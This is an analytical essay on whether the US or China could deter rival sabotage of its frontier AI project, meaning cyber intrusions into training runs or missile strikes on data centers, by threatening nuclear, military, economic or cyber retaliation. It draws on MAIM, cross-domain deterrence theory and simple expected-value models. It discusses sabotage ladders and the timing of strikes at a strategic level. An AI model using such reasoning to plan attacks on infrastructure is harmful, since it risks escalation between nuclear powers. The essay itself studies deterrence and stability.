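# Could a state deter sabotage of its AI program by threatening retaliation in another domain?

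## Why would a state need to threaten retaliation to protect its AI program?

Cross-domain deterrence means using a threat in one domain of conflict to prevent an attack in another. Strategists distinguish nuclear, conventional military, cyber, space and economic domains. A government might threaten trade sanctions to prevent a cyberattack, or missile strikes to prevent an attack on its satellites.

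Companies in the United States and China are racing to build AI more capable than any that exists today, and a large enough lead could shift the balance of power between the two states. The state that is behind can try to catch up, or it can try to sabotage the leader's AI project, which includes its data centers, chips, staff, code and trained models. Sabotage here means any deliberate act by a rival state that disables, delays or corrupts such a project, whether by a hidden cyber operation or by a missile. It might leave the victim with little AI to retaliate with, but the victim would still have its nuclear weapons, conventional forces, cyber units and economic leverage, and could threaten in advance to use them in response. Whether a rival would believe that threat, and hold back because of it, is an open question.

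### Large buildings, few suppliers

A finished AI model is a file that its owner can copy and hide, but the equipment needed to make one is much harder to hide. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes today's route to breakthrough AI as amassing computing power, in the form of vast numbers of specialized chips inside massive data centers. The largest of these sites draw as much power as a city and are fixed in place. Satellites can photograph them and missiles can reach them. Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

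There are few alternatives further up the supply chain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) writes that AI depends on the most advanced chip factories, the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, and elite engineers who number in the hundreds. Geography makes this worse for the United States. In Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, two American proponents of AI deterrence call their country's reliance on Taiwan for AI chips a "glaring vulnerability".

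The companies are exposed too. They are private firms with large staffs and many outside suppliers, and they have to keep out a major power's intelligence services. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, Ferren, Segal and Doshi judge that the United States lacks the defenses to combat China's hacking apparatus. The report covers critical networks in general, not AI laboratories specifically, but the laboratories face the same hackers.

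In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider AI projects visible and open to sabotage as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. A project that needed fewer chips, or could spread them over many small sites, would be harder to find and cripple. Barnett and Scher write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development.

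### What a rival might fear

Attacking another great power's flagship industry is dangerous, so a government would need a strong reason to do it. The more familiar reason is fear of domination. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that if only one state had AI that could do the work of first-rate scientists and engineers, it might quickly develop "superweapons" and might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

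Lawfare, a publication on national security law, discusses the most specific version of this claim, made by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, to find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In his view, the first nuclear-armed country to have it would soon be the only nuclear-armed country, and could demand tribute or annex territory. The Lawfare contributors are unsure that he is right, because nuclear arsenals might be quite resistant. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from West Point, says a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defenses and disables enemy command systems is possible, but that expert opinion on the size and timing of such effects shifts almost monthly. This uncertainty would do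 little to reassure a worried government, which would have to decide about sabotage before anyone could test the claim.

The other fear is that a state will accidentally lose control of its AI. This would endanger every other state as well, according to *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online summary of the case for AI deterrence (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Some people building these systems share part of this worry. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. They wrote that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and that doing so would pose serious risks. The signatories asked for coordination, but a foreign government could read their letter as grounds for stopping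 an American project by force.

These fears call for different kinds of reassurance. A promise to share the benefits of AI, or not to use it for conquest, might calm a rival that fears domination, but it does nothing to address the fear of an accident.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, built a theory of deterrence on these fears. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state holds back from an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI because it expects rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The paper presents MAIM partly as a description of current conditions, arguing that the AI powers already live under it because sabotage is relatively easy.

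They arrange the possible interventions as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, to learn what a rival is building and how far along it is. The next is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers degrade the work. If that is too weak, the state can launch overt cyberattacks. Physical strikes on data centers are a step above, though the authors think they are probably unnecessary. The top rung is wider hostilities that spread beyond AI.

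The threatened sabotage is preventive. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reconstructs the argument as saying that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone, and will therefore forcibly stop it. The Time essay gives an example in which Beijing takes the lead and nears AI that can improve itself, and Washington threatens cyberattacks on Chinese data centers. The essay predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would do much the same if the United States were ahead. It also says that a destabilizing AI project "will provoke retaliation", which is an odd use of the word, since the project has attacked nobody. Retaliation ordinarily means harming an attacker in response to an attack, which is what the victim of the sabotage might do next.

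The leading state can answer MAIM's threat of sabotage with its own threat to retaliate in another domain if rivals attack its AI project. Barnett and Scher list whether attacks would prompt further escalation among the open research questions about a world of mutual sabotage, and they rate the risk of war in such a world as high. If the leader's threat works, rivals lose the ability to deter it through sabotage, which MAIM depends on. Otherwise, the leading project survives only as long as rivals tolerate it.

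### The vocabulary of deterrence

A state deters an act by changing what the other side expects to result from it. In deterrence by punishment, the state threatens to retaliate after an attack. The standard case is mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff from which MAIM takes its name. Even if a nuclear first strike had achieved everything its planners hoped, the other superpower's retaliation would have made it a catastrophe for the side that launched it.

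Deterrence by denial works by making an attack unlikely to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), from the research organization RAND, proposes something like this for the United States. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) The plan is to make the country's AI ecosystem resilient enough to ride out disruption, which would leave a saboteur with less to gain. Although its name echoes MAD, MAIM also relies more on denial than on punishment. It threatens to keep a state that races for dominance from achieving it, and need not threaten any further penalty.

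A threat of punishment depends on its credibility, or how strongly the other side believes the state would carry it out. Having the means to punish is not enough. The United States has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, very capable cyber units and extensive financial power, yet Ferren and colleagues conclude that it has no "credible deterrent" to Chinese hacking. The hackers presumably know about the arsenal but do not expect Washington to use it over an intrusion.

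A state's threshold is the point at which it says or implies that it will retaliate. This can be a level of harm or a kind of act. If a government promises to retaliate for any missile attack on a data center but says nothing about hacking, its rivals know roughly where the danger begins and have good reason to stay just short of it. For AI, states mostly have to guess where the thresholds are. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a race for superintelligence could bring confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear.

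There is also the survivable second strike, which depends on forces that can absorb a first attack and still do unacceptable damage to the attacker. Missile submarines are the usual example, because an enemy might destroy every silo and bomber base on land but cannot count on finding the submarines.

### Why the answer must come from elsewhere

Nuclear weapons are both the target of a first strike and the means of retaliating against it. Delaney notes that the victim would launch whatever warheads survived. An attacker who destroys most of an arsenal therefore still has to fear the rest.

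An AI project offers no such protection. Until training is complete, it mainly provides the prospect of a future capability, which the saboteur attacks to prevent. The chips and buildings are not weapons. Copies of a half-trained model may survive in storage, and the victim's older models would still work. Its cyber units might well use those older models to retaliate, but the retaliation would then come from the cyber units, with tools the state had before the attack.

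The victim could retaliate by sabotaging the attacker's own AI project, but that also takes hackers or missiles, and the threat is weaker against a state that attacks because it is losing the race. Such a state has less of a project to lose, and it may be content for both sides to stand still while the damage lasts. To deter it, the leader has to threaten something it values more than its place in the race, using forces that the sabotage leaves intact. Those forces lie in other domains, and it is harder to say whether they can protect an AI project the way submarines protect a nuclear arsenal.

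### The discussion in Washington

Planners in Washington have begun to consider sabotage in some detail, mostly from the attacker's side. The most prominent example is *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific Security Program and worked on national security in the Obama administration. He asks how the United States and China would behave if AGI were imminent or already here, and doesn't forecast when it will arrive.

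Stokes is skeptical that the winner takes everything. He writes that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which could sometimes prove unworkable. But two of his nine recommendations concern action against a Chinese project. One is that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The other is that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

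According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes writes in the report that a "laggard state" could try to sabotage the leader's systems by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French trade site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, reports that he considers bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war. These passages suggest that an attacker would place the leader's threshold for large-scale retaliation somewhere between cyberattacks and bombing.

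Stokes returned to the subject at an online event on September 3, a week after the report came out. He urged the United States to start preparing for extreme measures, including state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centers, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 三立新聞網's *陸恐先實現「通用人工智慧」* (2026). He reportedly added that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such steps.

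The report drew hostile reactions in both China and the United States. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), from the German technology press, reports that Chinese state media equated armed attacks on civilian infrastructure with terrorism. It also quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who called the idea reckless because it risked direct war between two nuclear powers. Such condemnation is some evidence that a strike would bring a severe response, but much weaker evidence that a quiet cyber operation would.

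Stokes imagined the United States as the state that had fallen behind. American models are now ahead, which makes an American project the more tempting target. A planner in Beijing who applied Stokes's reasoning would conclude that hacking such a project is a tolerable risk, unless Washington had given reason to think otherwise.

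## What makes a threat in one domain deter an attack in another?

American strategists took up this question in the late 2000s, when they were worried about attacks on satellites and computer networks. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, and Russian cyberattacks disrupted Estonia. The US armed forces depended heavily on space and cyberspace and could defend neither well. Retaliating in kind was unlikely to work well because other states relied on satellites and networks much less, as Manzo noted in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations* (2011), a National Defense University paper. The leader of an AI race has a similar problem with a rival whose project is smaller.

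In 2010 the Pentagon invited outside scholars to classified briefings on cross-domain deterrence, according to *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016). Lindsay and Gartzke, both political scientists, later edited the main academic volume in the field, *Cross-domain deterrence* (2019).

### Is it a new idea?

States made cross-domain threats long before anyone named them. Britain's navy discouraged stronger continental armies from invading, and Sparta's army faced Athens's fleet. Manzo calls cross-domain deterrence "neither new nor rare", and thinks the recent interest in it is about how to protect satellites and networks. In *One if by Land, and Two if by Sea*, Gannon (2022) counted the domains in which states took military action during 412 international crises between 1918 and 2015. Most often the two sides fought across domains, about as frequently in earlier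 decades as in recent ones. Cross-domain crises were less violent than those in which both sides used similar means, and lasted no longer.

The link between changing domains and restraint is mildly reassuring for a government considering a cross-domain response. But states may change domains when they already want to keep a quarrel small, in which case the change did not cause the restraint. Most crises before 2015 also offer little evidence about cyber operations against a highly valued industry.

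Lindsay and Gartzke agree that the practice is ancient, but claim that their theory of it is new. Cold War theorists mostly asked how nuclear weapons could prevent nuclear war, so they had little reason to study the choice between kinds of threat. Lindsay and Gartzke make that choice the central question and treat the nuclear standoff as a special case. Sweijs and Zilincik, in *The Essence of Cross Domain Deterrence*, identify some writers who keep the traditional theory and study how to apply it, and others who go further and stretch "deterrence" until it no longer depends on fear. The traditional theory is enough for AI sabotage, since the saboteur still weighs the harm it risks against the benefits.

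### More options for both sides

Suppose a hidden cyber operation disables a large data center and ruins a training run that was months along. A government that considers only cyber responses can hack back or do nothing. If it considers other domains, it can also impose sanctions, move warships or bomb a military base. In slides on deterring cyber operations, Schneider (2018) counts this wide range of punishments as an advantage. She adds that the other side can more easily notice punishments outside cyberspace, which may make the threat more credible. She lists proportionality and escalation as drawbacks.

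The attacker has more options too. Lindsay and Gartzke borrow the phrase "design around" to describe how an attacker responds to successful deterrence by looking for an option that the threat does not cover. If the threat covers only attacks on data centers, the attacker might target a supplier instead.

*New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, a 2018 RAND paper by Mallory, imagines a conflict that escalates in nine steps. It starts with an online trolling campaign, passes through proxy fighters, a terrorist attack and the blinding of satellites before conventional war breaks out, and ends with nuclear weapons. Most of the steps cross into a different domain, and several skip intermediate levels of escalation that a planner might have expected. Mallory says cross-domain deterrence is in effect only when the opponent has no incentive to start or escalate a conflict at any threshold in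 any domain. Almost no state has met that standard, and a government protecting its AI industry would have to accept less than full deterrence.

Having many ways to retaliate can also weaken a threat. Lindsay and Gartzke point out that leaders facing many options may not know what they would do, and a government cannot credibly promise a response it hasn't worked out. A saboteur who suspects that the victim would spend weeks arguing over sanctions, naval deployments and cyberattacks has some reason to go ahead.

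### Winning and warning

Military forces do two jobs that Lindsay and Gartzke call winning and warning. Winning means getting one's way by force if deterrence fails. Warning means convincing the other side beforehand, so that nobody has to fight. Forces that are good at one are often poor at the other. Aircraft are deadly, but a government can fly them home overnight, so their presence is weak evidence of its intentions. Ground troops are slow and hard to extract, which makes them a better sign that the government means to stay.

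In *Politics by many other means*, Lindsay and Gartzke (2020) rate the domains on this basis. They give land forces and nuclear weapons the advantage in credibility, and sea and air forces the advantage in fighting. They rate cyber operations well for their low cost and risk but poorly for credibility. They acknowledge that these are broad judgments with many exceptions. By these ratings, hacking back would be the cheapest and least dangerous response to the disabling of a data center, but threatening to do so would be among the least convincing deterrents.

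In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) describe a "cyber commitment problem": a cyber weapon is hard to threaten with because it depends on a flaw that the target doesn't know about. If the attacker describes the threat in enough detail to be believed, the target can find and fix the flaw, but a vague threat sounds like a bluff. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A nuclear missile remains almost as threatening after the enemy learns about it, because there is no good defense. The Soviet Union, though secretive about nearly everything, paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites look at its bases.

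Gartzke and Lindsay warn of the danger when one state hacks the systems that control an enemy's nuclear weapons. In a crisis, the hacking state knows it has an advantage and sees no need to back down, but it would lose that advantage by revealing it. The victim still believes its deterrent works, so it stands firm too. Each side expects the other to back down, and war is more likely than if neither had hacked anything. They consider this most dangerous between a strong state and a weaker one, such as the United States and North Korea.

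Their argument also applies to AI sabotage. The victim will need to threaten with forces it can display, which means forces outside cyberspace. The saboteur has its own commitment problem, which complicates MAIM. A state that has secretly gained access to a rival's data center cannot prove it without losing that access, so it does better to use the access than to threaten with it. And a rival able to penetrate a guarded AI project may have penetrated the victim's military networks too. It might then doubt that the victim could retaliate, even though the victim made its threats in good faith.

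The problem has exceptions. A state can gain a general reputation for skill, as the United States probably did when Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks became public. Some intrusions are also too deep for the target to remove quickly, which gives the intruder a short time to make demands. But in *The Myth of Cyberwar*, Gartzke concludes that cyberwar alone cannot achieve conquest, and in most cases cannot coerce either.

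### What is a training run worth?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that states tend to respond to each other in "the same currency". When a response resembles the offense, the other side can more easily understand it and see what provoked it. If a government responds to the hacking of a data center by sinking a ship, the attacker may see the sinking as a new act of aggression.

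Manzo writes that during the Cold War, states broadly agreed on a ladder of escalation that ran from conventional weapons through chemical and biological ones to nuclear. They have not agreed on where attacks on satellites and networks belong on that ladder. He expects states to agree most easily about a response that hits the same type of target with the same type of weapon. Agreement is hardest when the response falls in another domain, because states then need a shared standard for comparing different kinds of harm.

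In one of Manzo's examples, an enemy disables American spy satellites without destroying anything, and the United States bombs the enemy's air defenses so that it can send spy planes instead. The United States considers this proportionate because it only restores what the attack took away, but the enemy sees bombs falling on its territory in return for some jammed satellites. Manzo thinks the threat would be more credible if the United States explained in advance why an attack on its satellites would lead it to bomb air defenses. The enemy might still call the bombing an escalation, but it would have expected it.

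A government can judge proportion in two main ways. It can compare the weapons, answering hacking with hacking and missiles with missiles, or it can compare the effects, whatever caused them. Manzo favors comparing effects, and American officials have generally agreed. In 2013 General Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of responding to cyberattacks with "destructive effects", and Defense One's *When Would Cyber War Lead to Real War?* (2013) took this to mean that a response need not use the same means as the attack. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review extended this reasoning to nuclear weapons.

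Judging proportionality by effects suits AI badly, even if it sounds fairer. When a ship sinks, both sides can count the dead and estimate the cost of replacing the ship. A ruined training run may kill nobody, and most of its value lies in a future model that might have disappointed its developers. The victim has every reason to call the loss historic, while the attacker can describe it as wasted electricity and a few months' delay. Both could be sincere and still disagree enormously about what retaliation would be proportionate.

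Judging an attack by the weapon used avoids this dispute, but it favors hackers. A cyber operation that ended a country's lead in AI would count for less than a missile that broke some windows. Past American behavior may lead rivals to expect such leniency. In *Cross-Domain Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, a chapter of the 2019 volume, Nacht, Schuster and Uribe look at cases from the Korean War to Stuxnet and find that the United States generally stayed at first in the domain where a crisis began, then moved to others cautiously. A rival that knew this record would expect the United States to respond to the hacking of a data center with hacking first.

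### Lines that both sides can see

Schelling thought that limits in war hold because both sides recognize them and expect each other to. Such limits are conventions, and they often have little to do with how much damage an act causes. Armies in Europe kept poison gas off the battlefield in the Second World War, though a small amount would have done less harm than an ordinary bombardment. A complete ban was easy to understand, whereas a rule allowing a little gas would have led to arguments about how much. Rivers and borders make good limits for similar reasons.

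For AI sabotage, the obvious thresholds for retaliation are physical destruction, deaths, and attacks on a state's home territory. A missile striking an American data center would cross at least one of these and probably all three. A corrupted training run might cross only the last, which foreign hackers already cross every day. A government could announce a different threshold, such as any sabotage that delays a project by three months, but outsiders could not see when an attacker had crossed it, and even the company might be unsure whether it had lost three months or two.

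Attackers exploit such doubts. Mallory describes how states act through proxies and blur the facts so that the defender loses time and a strong response looks excessive. Manzo warns that if officials and newspapers call every theft of data a "cyberattack", rivals will notice that these supposed attacks bring no military response, and will discount threats about real ones. AI companies are likely to face a lot of espionage, and an intruder trying to steal a model can look much like one trying to ruin it. Each theft that a government tolerates may therefore make its warnings about sabotage a little less believable. More generally, Lewis notes in *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats* that some opponents will misread a threat and others will not feel threatened by it.

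### Threats that leave something to chance

No sane government would start a nuclear war over a data center, and its rivals know this. Schelling's solution was to threaten the risk of war instead. The state warns that an attack would set off a crisis that neither side fully controls, in which an accident or a frightened commander might start a war. This threat is easier to believe because leaders who would never order a nuclear war might still take a step that made one slightly more likely.

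After the sabotage of a data center, the victim might put its forces on alert and send warships toward the attacker's coast. Each move would increase the chance of a collision or a false alarm without being an act of war. Manzo suggests that American officials could honestly make this kind of threat about attacks on satellites and networks by saying they do not know how they would respond. The same would be true of attacks on AI programs, since no government has experience responding to them.

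The victim, however, runs the same risk as the attacker and has to want the protection enough to accept it. Manzo also notes that if a state advertises its fear of escalation, an adversary may conclude that threatening such attacks is a good way to win concessions. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt the whole approach because it seems to require leaders to behave irrationally or at random, and it is hard to say what that would mean in practice.

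### Safe at the top, dangerous below

In 1965, the political scientist Glenn Snyder described a related difficulty, now known as the stability-instability paradox. If two nuclear powers are both sure that neither will start a nuclear war, each can provoke the other in smaller ways with less fear of the consequences. Lindsay and Gartzke revisit the paradox for cyber conflict in *Coercion through Cyberspace*. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, they say that American threats of military retaliation are not credible against the minor intrusions that make up most cyber conflict, but may still discourage a crippling attack on vital infrastructure.

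Disabling a data center involves about as little violence as the intrusions that states put up with, but the stakes could be very high if the people who expect AI to decide the balance of power are right. The paradox is usually applied to conflicts in which violence and stakes rise together, and here they diverge. A victim that wants its threat to deter hidden sabotage has to persuade its rival that it will retaliate based on the stakes rather than the amount of violence. This may be hard while its own experts disagree about how much AI matters.

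### Binding oneself in advance

A state can make a threat more credible by making it hard for itself to back down. The simplest method is a public commitment. A president who promises on television to retaliate for sabotage will be hurt politically by doing nothing, and a rival can see that. Backing down also damages the country's reputation. Mallory writes that when a state bluffs and then gives in, opponents become much more likely to assume that it is bluffing the next time, and that this impression is hard to reverse. But a public commitment only binds a leader if the public finds out about the attack. When a training run fails for reasons that only a few engineers and intelligence officers suspect, the president can keep quiet without political damage, and the saboteur can count on that.

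A tripwire is something placed in the attacker's way that the state could not let be destroyed without responding. American troops in Cold War Europe could probably not have stopped a Soviet invasion. Schelling argued that their role was to die if the Soviets attacked, because no president could then have stayed out of the war. Some of NATO's newer members see the alliance's forces the same way. *Deterrence by Punishment or Denial?* (Noll, Bojang and Rietjens, 2021) reports that all the Lithuanians asked about the NATO battlegroup in their country described it as a tripwire, though one with some military uses.

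A government could try something similar by stationing soldiers at a data center or running military systems on the same site. This would make a missile strike a more serious attack, but it would do much less to deter hackers, who can sabotage the computing without hurting a soldier. It would also make the site a more legitimate target in wartime.

The most drastic method is to take the decision away from the leader. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy the world if anyone attacks, but keeps it secret. Gartzke and Lindsay use the film to show that a deterrent doesn't work if adversaries don't know about it. Governments can take the less extreme step of delegating authority to commanders, but this raises the chance of a mistake. Arie reports in *New Domains and Nuclear Weapons Systems* that the scholars Erica Lonergan and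 Keren Yarhi-Milo have warned that an American cyberattack on Russia's nuclear command system might lead Moscow to delegate launch authority, which would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

An automatic response to the loss of a data center would be especially prone to error, because data centers sometimes fail by accident and a third country might stage an attack to look like the work of a rival. If a government automates any part of its response, it would be wise to choose measures it can undo, such as a freeze on trade or assets. Mallory prefers reversible measures that carry no risk of escalation, because they leave both sides a way to back down. However, a saboteur may be more willing to accept a penalty that it expects the victim to lift later.

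## How costly must the threatened retaliation be, and would the victim carry it out?

A penalty deters only if it outweighs what the saboteur hopes to gain. In a simple two-step model, a rival first decides whether to sabotage an AI project. If it does, the victim then decides whether to retaliate in another domain.

### The attacker's decision

Sabotage may fail, so the attacker has to discount what it hopes to gain. Let p be the chance that the sabotage works and G the value to the attacker of the delay it would cause. On average, the attack brings in p × G. The attacker pays for it only if the victim identifies the culprit, which has chance a, and then chooses to retaliate, which has chance r. If the retaliation costs the attacker C, the average penalty is a × r × C. The rival therefore holds back if

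a × r × C > p × G

The figures in this example are invented, and only their proportions matter. Suppose the sabotage has a 60 percent chance of working and the delay is worth 100 to the attacker, so the attacker gains 60 on average. The victim has an even chance of identifying the attacker and, if it does, a 20 percent chance of retaliating. The attacker then faces retaliation one time in ten, so C, the harm that retaliation would do to it, must exceed 600 to deter the attack. A threat just large enough to cancel the attacker's gain of 100 would be only a sixth of the size needed.

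Other figures give very different answers:

| Invented case | p | G | a | r | C must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 600 |
| Better-hidden sabotage | 0.6 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3,000 |
| Missile strike | 0.6 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.8 | about 79 |
| More resilient project | 0.3 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 150 |
| Delay worth three times as much | 0.6 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1,800 |
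| The same, with a more determined victim | 0.6 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 600 |

The well-hidden cyberattack and the missile strike cause the same delay, but deterring the cyberattack requires a threat almost forty times as large. A threat more than large enough to deter the missile strike may therefore fail to deter the cyberattack.

If resilience halves both the sabotage's chance of success and the value of the delay, the required penalty falls to a quarter. The measures Frelinger and Mueller recommend would therefore let a government rely on a milder threat, which a rival would find easier to believe.

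Without some penalty, both sides may choose sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would be better off cooperating. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable. A threat of retaliation would subtract a × r × C from what a state gains by sabotage. If that amount is large enough, restraint becomes the better choice.

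### When the attack succeeds

A nuclear first strike that succeeds also prevents retaliation. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be before such a strike is worthwhile. Let s be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, I the cost of the strike, and D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. The prize must then be worth more than

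(I + (1 − s) × D) / s

Suppose I is 10 and D is 1,000. A strike with a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy is then worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 122. If the chance falls to 50 percent, the prize must exceed 1,020. Survivable forces deter so well because they reduce the chance that a strike will disarm the enemy.

Sabotaging an AI project leaves the victim's other forces intact, so the average penalty in the model does not shrink as p rises. Better sabotage increases the attacker's gain but does not protect the attacker from retaliation unless the sabotage is also better hidden.

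Tan is much more pessimistic about the AI race itself. If a badly designed AGI would ruin everyone, a state cannot escape by letting its rival build AGI first, so fear of it does not slow the race, however terrible the ruin would be. Tan also sees no credible second strike in this race, because the first state to control AGI would dominate the others completely. This second argument applies once a state has AGI, but a saboteur attacks earlier, when the leading state can still retaliate with all its other capabilities.

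The same reasoning limits what retaliation can do, since a penalty deters only if a state can avoid it by holding back. A rival that expects to lose its independence to the leading project has less to lose from a war than C suggests. Mistaken blame also weakens the threat. Suppose a rival that holds back still has a 20 percent chance of being blamed for an accident or somebody else's attack. Holding back then lowers its risk of blame by only 30 percentage points, from 50 to 20, so in the starting case C would have to exceed 1,000 instead of 600.

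### Large threats and likely ones

Although the table treats r and C as independent, r usually falls as C rises. A response that would hurt the attacker more is usually also more dangerous for the victim, who is then less likely to carry it out. Deterrence depends on the product of the two, and in the starting case r × C has to exceed 120.

Suppose a trade penalty would cost the attacker 200, and the attacker thinks there is an even chance that the victim will impose it. The expected loss is 100, slightly too little to deter the attacker. A bombing campaign that would inflict a loss of 1,000 and has a 15 percent chance of happening gives an expected loss of 150, which is enough. A nuclear attack might inflict a loss of 100,000. If the attacker puts its chance at one in 2,000, the expected loss is 50 and the threat fails, but at one in 500 it is 200 and the threat works. No government can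 estimate its rival's intentions that precisely, so we can't tell from the model whether a nuclear threat would deter sabotage. The model does show that a threat the attacker considers extremely unlikely could still matter if the damage were great enough.

Average outcomes may also be the wrong way to predict what leaders will do. Some would refuse any gamble that could end in a destroyed city, however small the chance. Others might take a gamble with a terrible average outcome if they were convinced they were about to lose everything.

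### The victim's decision

The attacker's choice depends on r, which depends on what the victim would do after an attack. Game theorists therefore solve a model like this by working backward from the last decision.

Bombing a naval base will not bring back a ruined training run, so a coldly rational government would ignore that loss when deciding whether to retaliate. Retaliation is worthwhile only if its future benefits outweigh its drawbacks, including the risk that the attacker will strike again in response. It might build a reputation for retaliating that discourages later attacks, stop attacks that are still going on, or leave the attacker weaker in the wider rivalry.

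Suppose the victim would lose 50 by retaliating, with a 40 percent chance of provoking a counter-blow that would bring a further loss of 300. Its expected loss is 170. Retaliating would lower the chance of another sabotage attack from 80 percent to 40 percent. The victim would lose 200 in such an attack, so the lower risk is worth 80. Weakening the attacker is worth another 40. The benefits total 120, which is less than the expected loss, so the victim does not retaliate. If the chance of a counter-blow were only 20 percent, the expected loss would fall to 110 and the victim would retaliate.

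An attacker that knew all these figures would know whether the victim would retaliate. In the first case it would set r at zero, and no penalty, however large, could deter it. In practice the attacker has to guess, and r is the probability it assigns to retaliation. This uncertainty helps a victim that would rather do nothing, because the attacker can't be sure of that. It also means that a victim that fully intends to retaliate may fail to deter an attack, because the attacker may doubt that it will. Committing in advance to retaliate helps a state because doing nothing would then leave it worse off too.

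The attacker can also influence r. By threatening a severe counterattack, it makes retaliation more harmful to the victim, much as the victim tries to make sabotage more harmful to the attacker. If both have nuclear weapons, the side that wants to preserve the status quo has an advantage, and after the attack that side is the saboteur.

How much the victim gains by retaliating depends on the domain it chooses. Sinking a ship might build a reputation for toughness but would not slow the attacker's AI project. Cutting off the attacker's chip supply might do both.

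### How long a reputation pays

If a threat fails to deter an attack, the usual reason to carry it out anyway is to preserve a reputation for following through. That reputation helps only in later disputes, and the arrival of AGI might shorten the time in which it is useful.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study retaliation in a model of an AI race without sabotage. In each round, two countries choose between a careful pace and a faster one that carries more risk for everybody. The game ends when AGI arrives, which may happen in any round. The countries can keep each other careful if both understand that once either accelerates, both will accelerate from then on and lose the benefits of cooperation. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If the chance of arrival is 10 percent a year, the countries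 can expect an average of nine more years of ordinary benefits, compared with one year if the chance is 50 percent.

A state whose project is sabotaged in the last year of the race would have little time to benefit from a reputation for retaliating. Its threat may also be less credible than the one in the model, where the punishment is to accelerate. Once one country accelerates, the other wants to accelerate anyway, so it would carry out that punishment. But sanctions or air strikes hurt the state that orders them, so it may not follow through.

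A reputation for resolve also protects a country's allies and territory, which governments expect to matter after AGI arrives. A leader who believed that AI would soon settle all such matters would give reputation less weight. Retaliation would then depend more on the other motives, above all the wish to stop attacks that are still under way.

### What a strike would gain

So far, G has been an invented number. Estimating it requires knowing roughly how long an attack would delay the victim. A 2026 quantitative model estimates this delay for physical strikes on American or Chinese computing power. It starts with forecasts of how much computing power each country will have and how fast researchers will find ways to use it more efficiently. It then removes part of the computing power and calculates how much later the country reaches a given level of AI. Its scenarios vary the amount destroyed,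 whether the attacker also hits chip production, whether it strikes once or repeatedly, and whether the victim reorganizes afterward.

The delays range from roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence cause delays of at most three years in every scenario.

Destroying data centers alone causes surprisingly little delay, even if the attacker eliminates 90 percent of the country's computing power, because the industry adds more each year than the last and the new chips soon make up for the loss. Attacks on chip production can cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but they have to come early, because by the time very powerful models exist, the victim has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking both makes the effect last longer without adding much to the peak. To do the most damage, a government would therefore have to strike when it has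 the least evidence that a strike is necessary.

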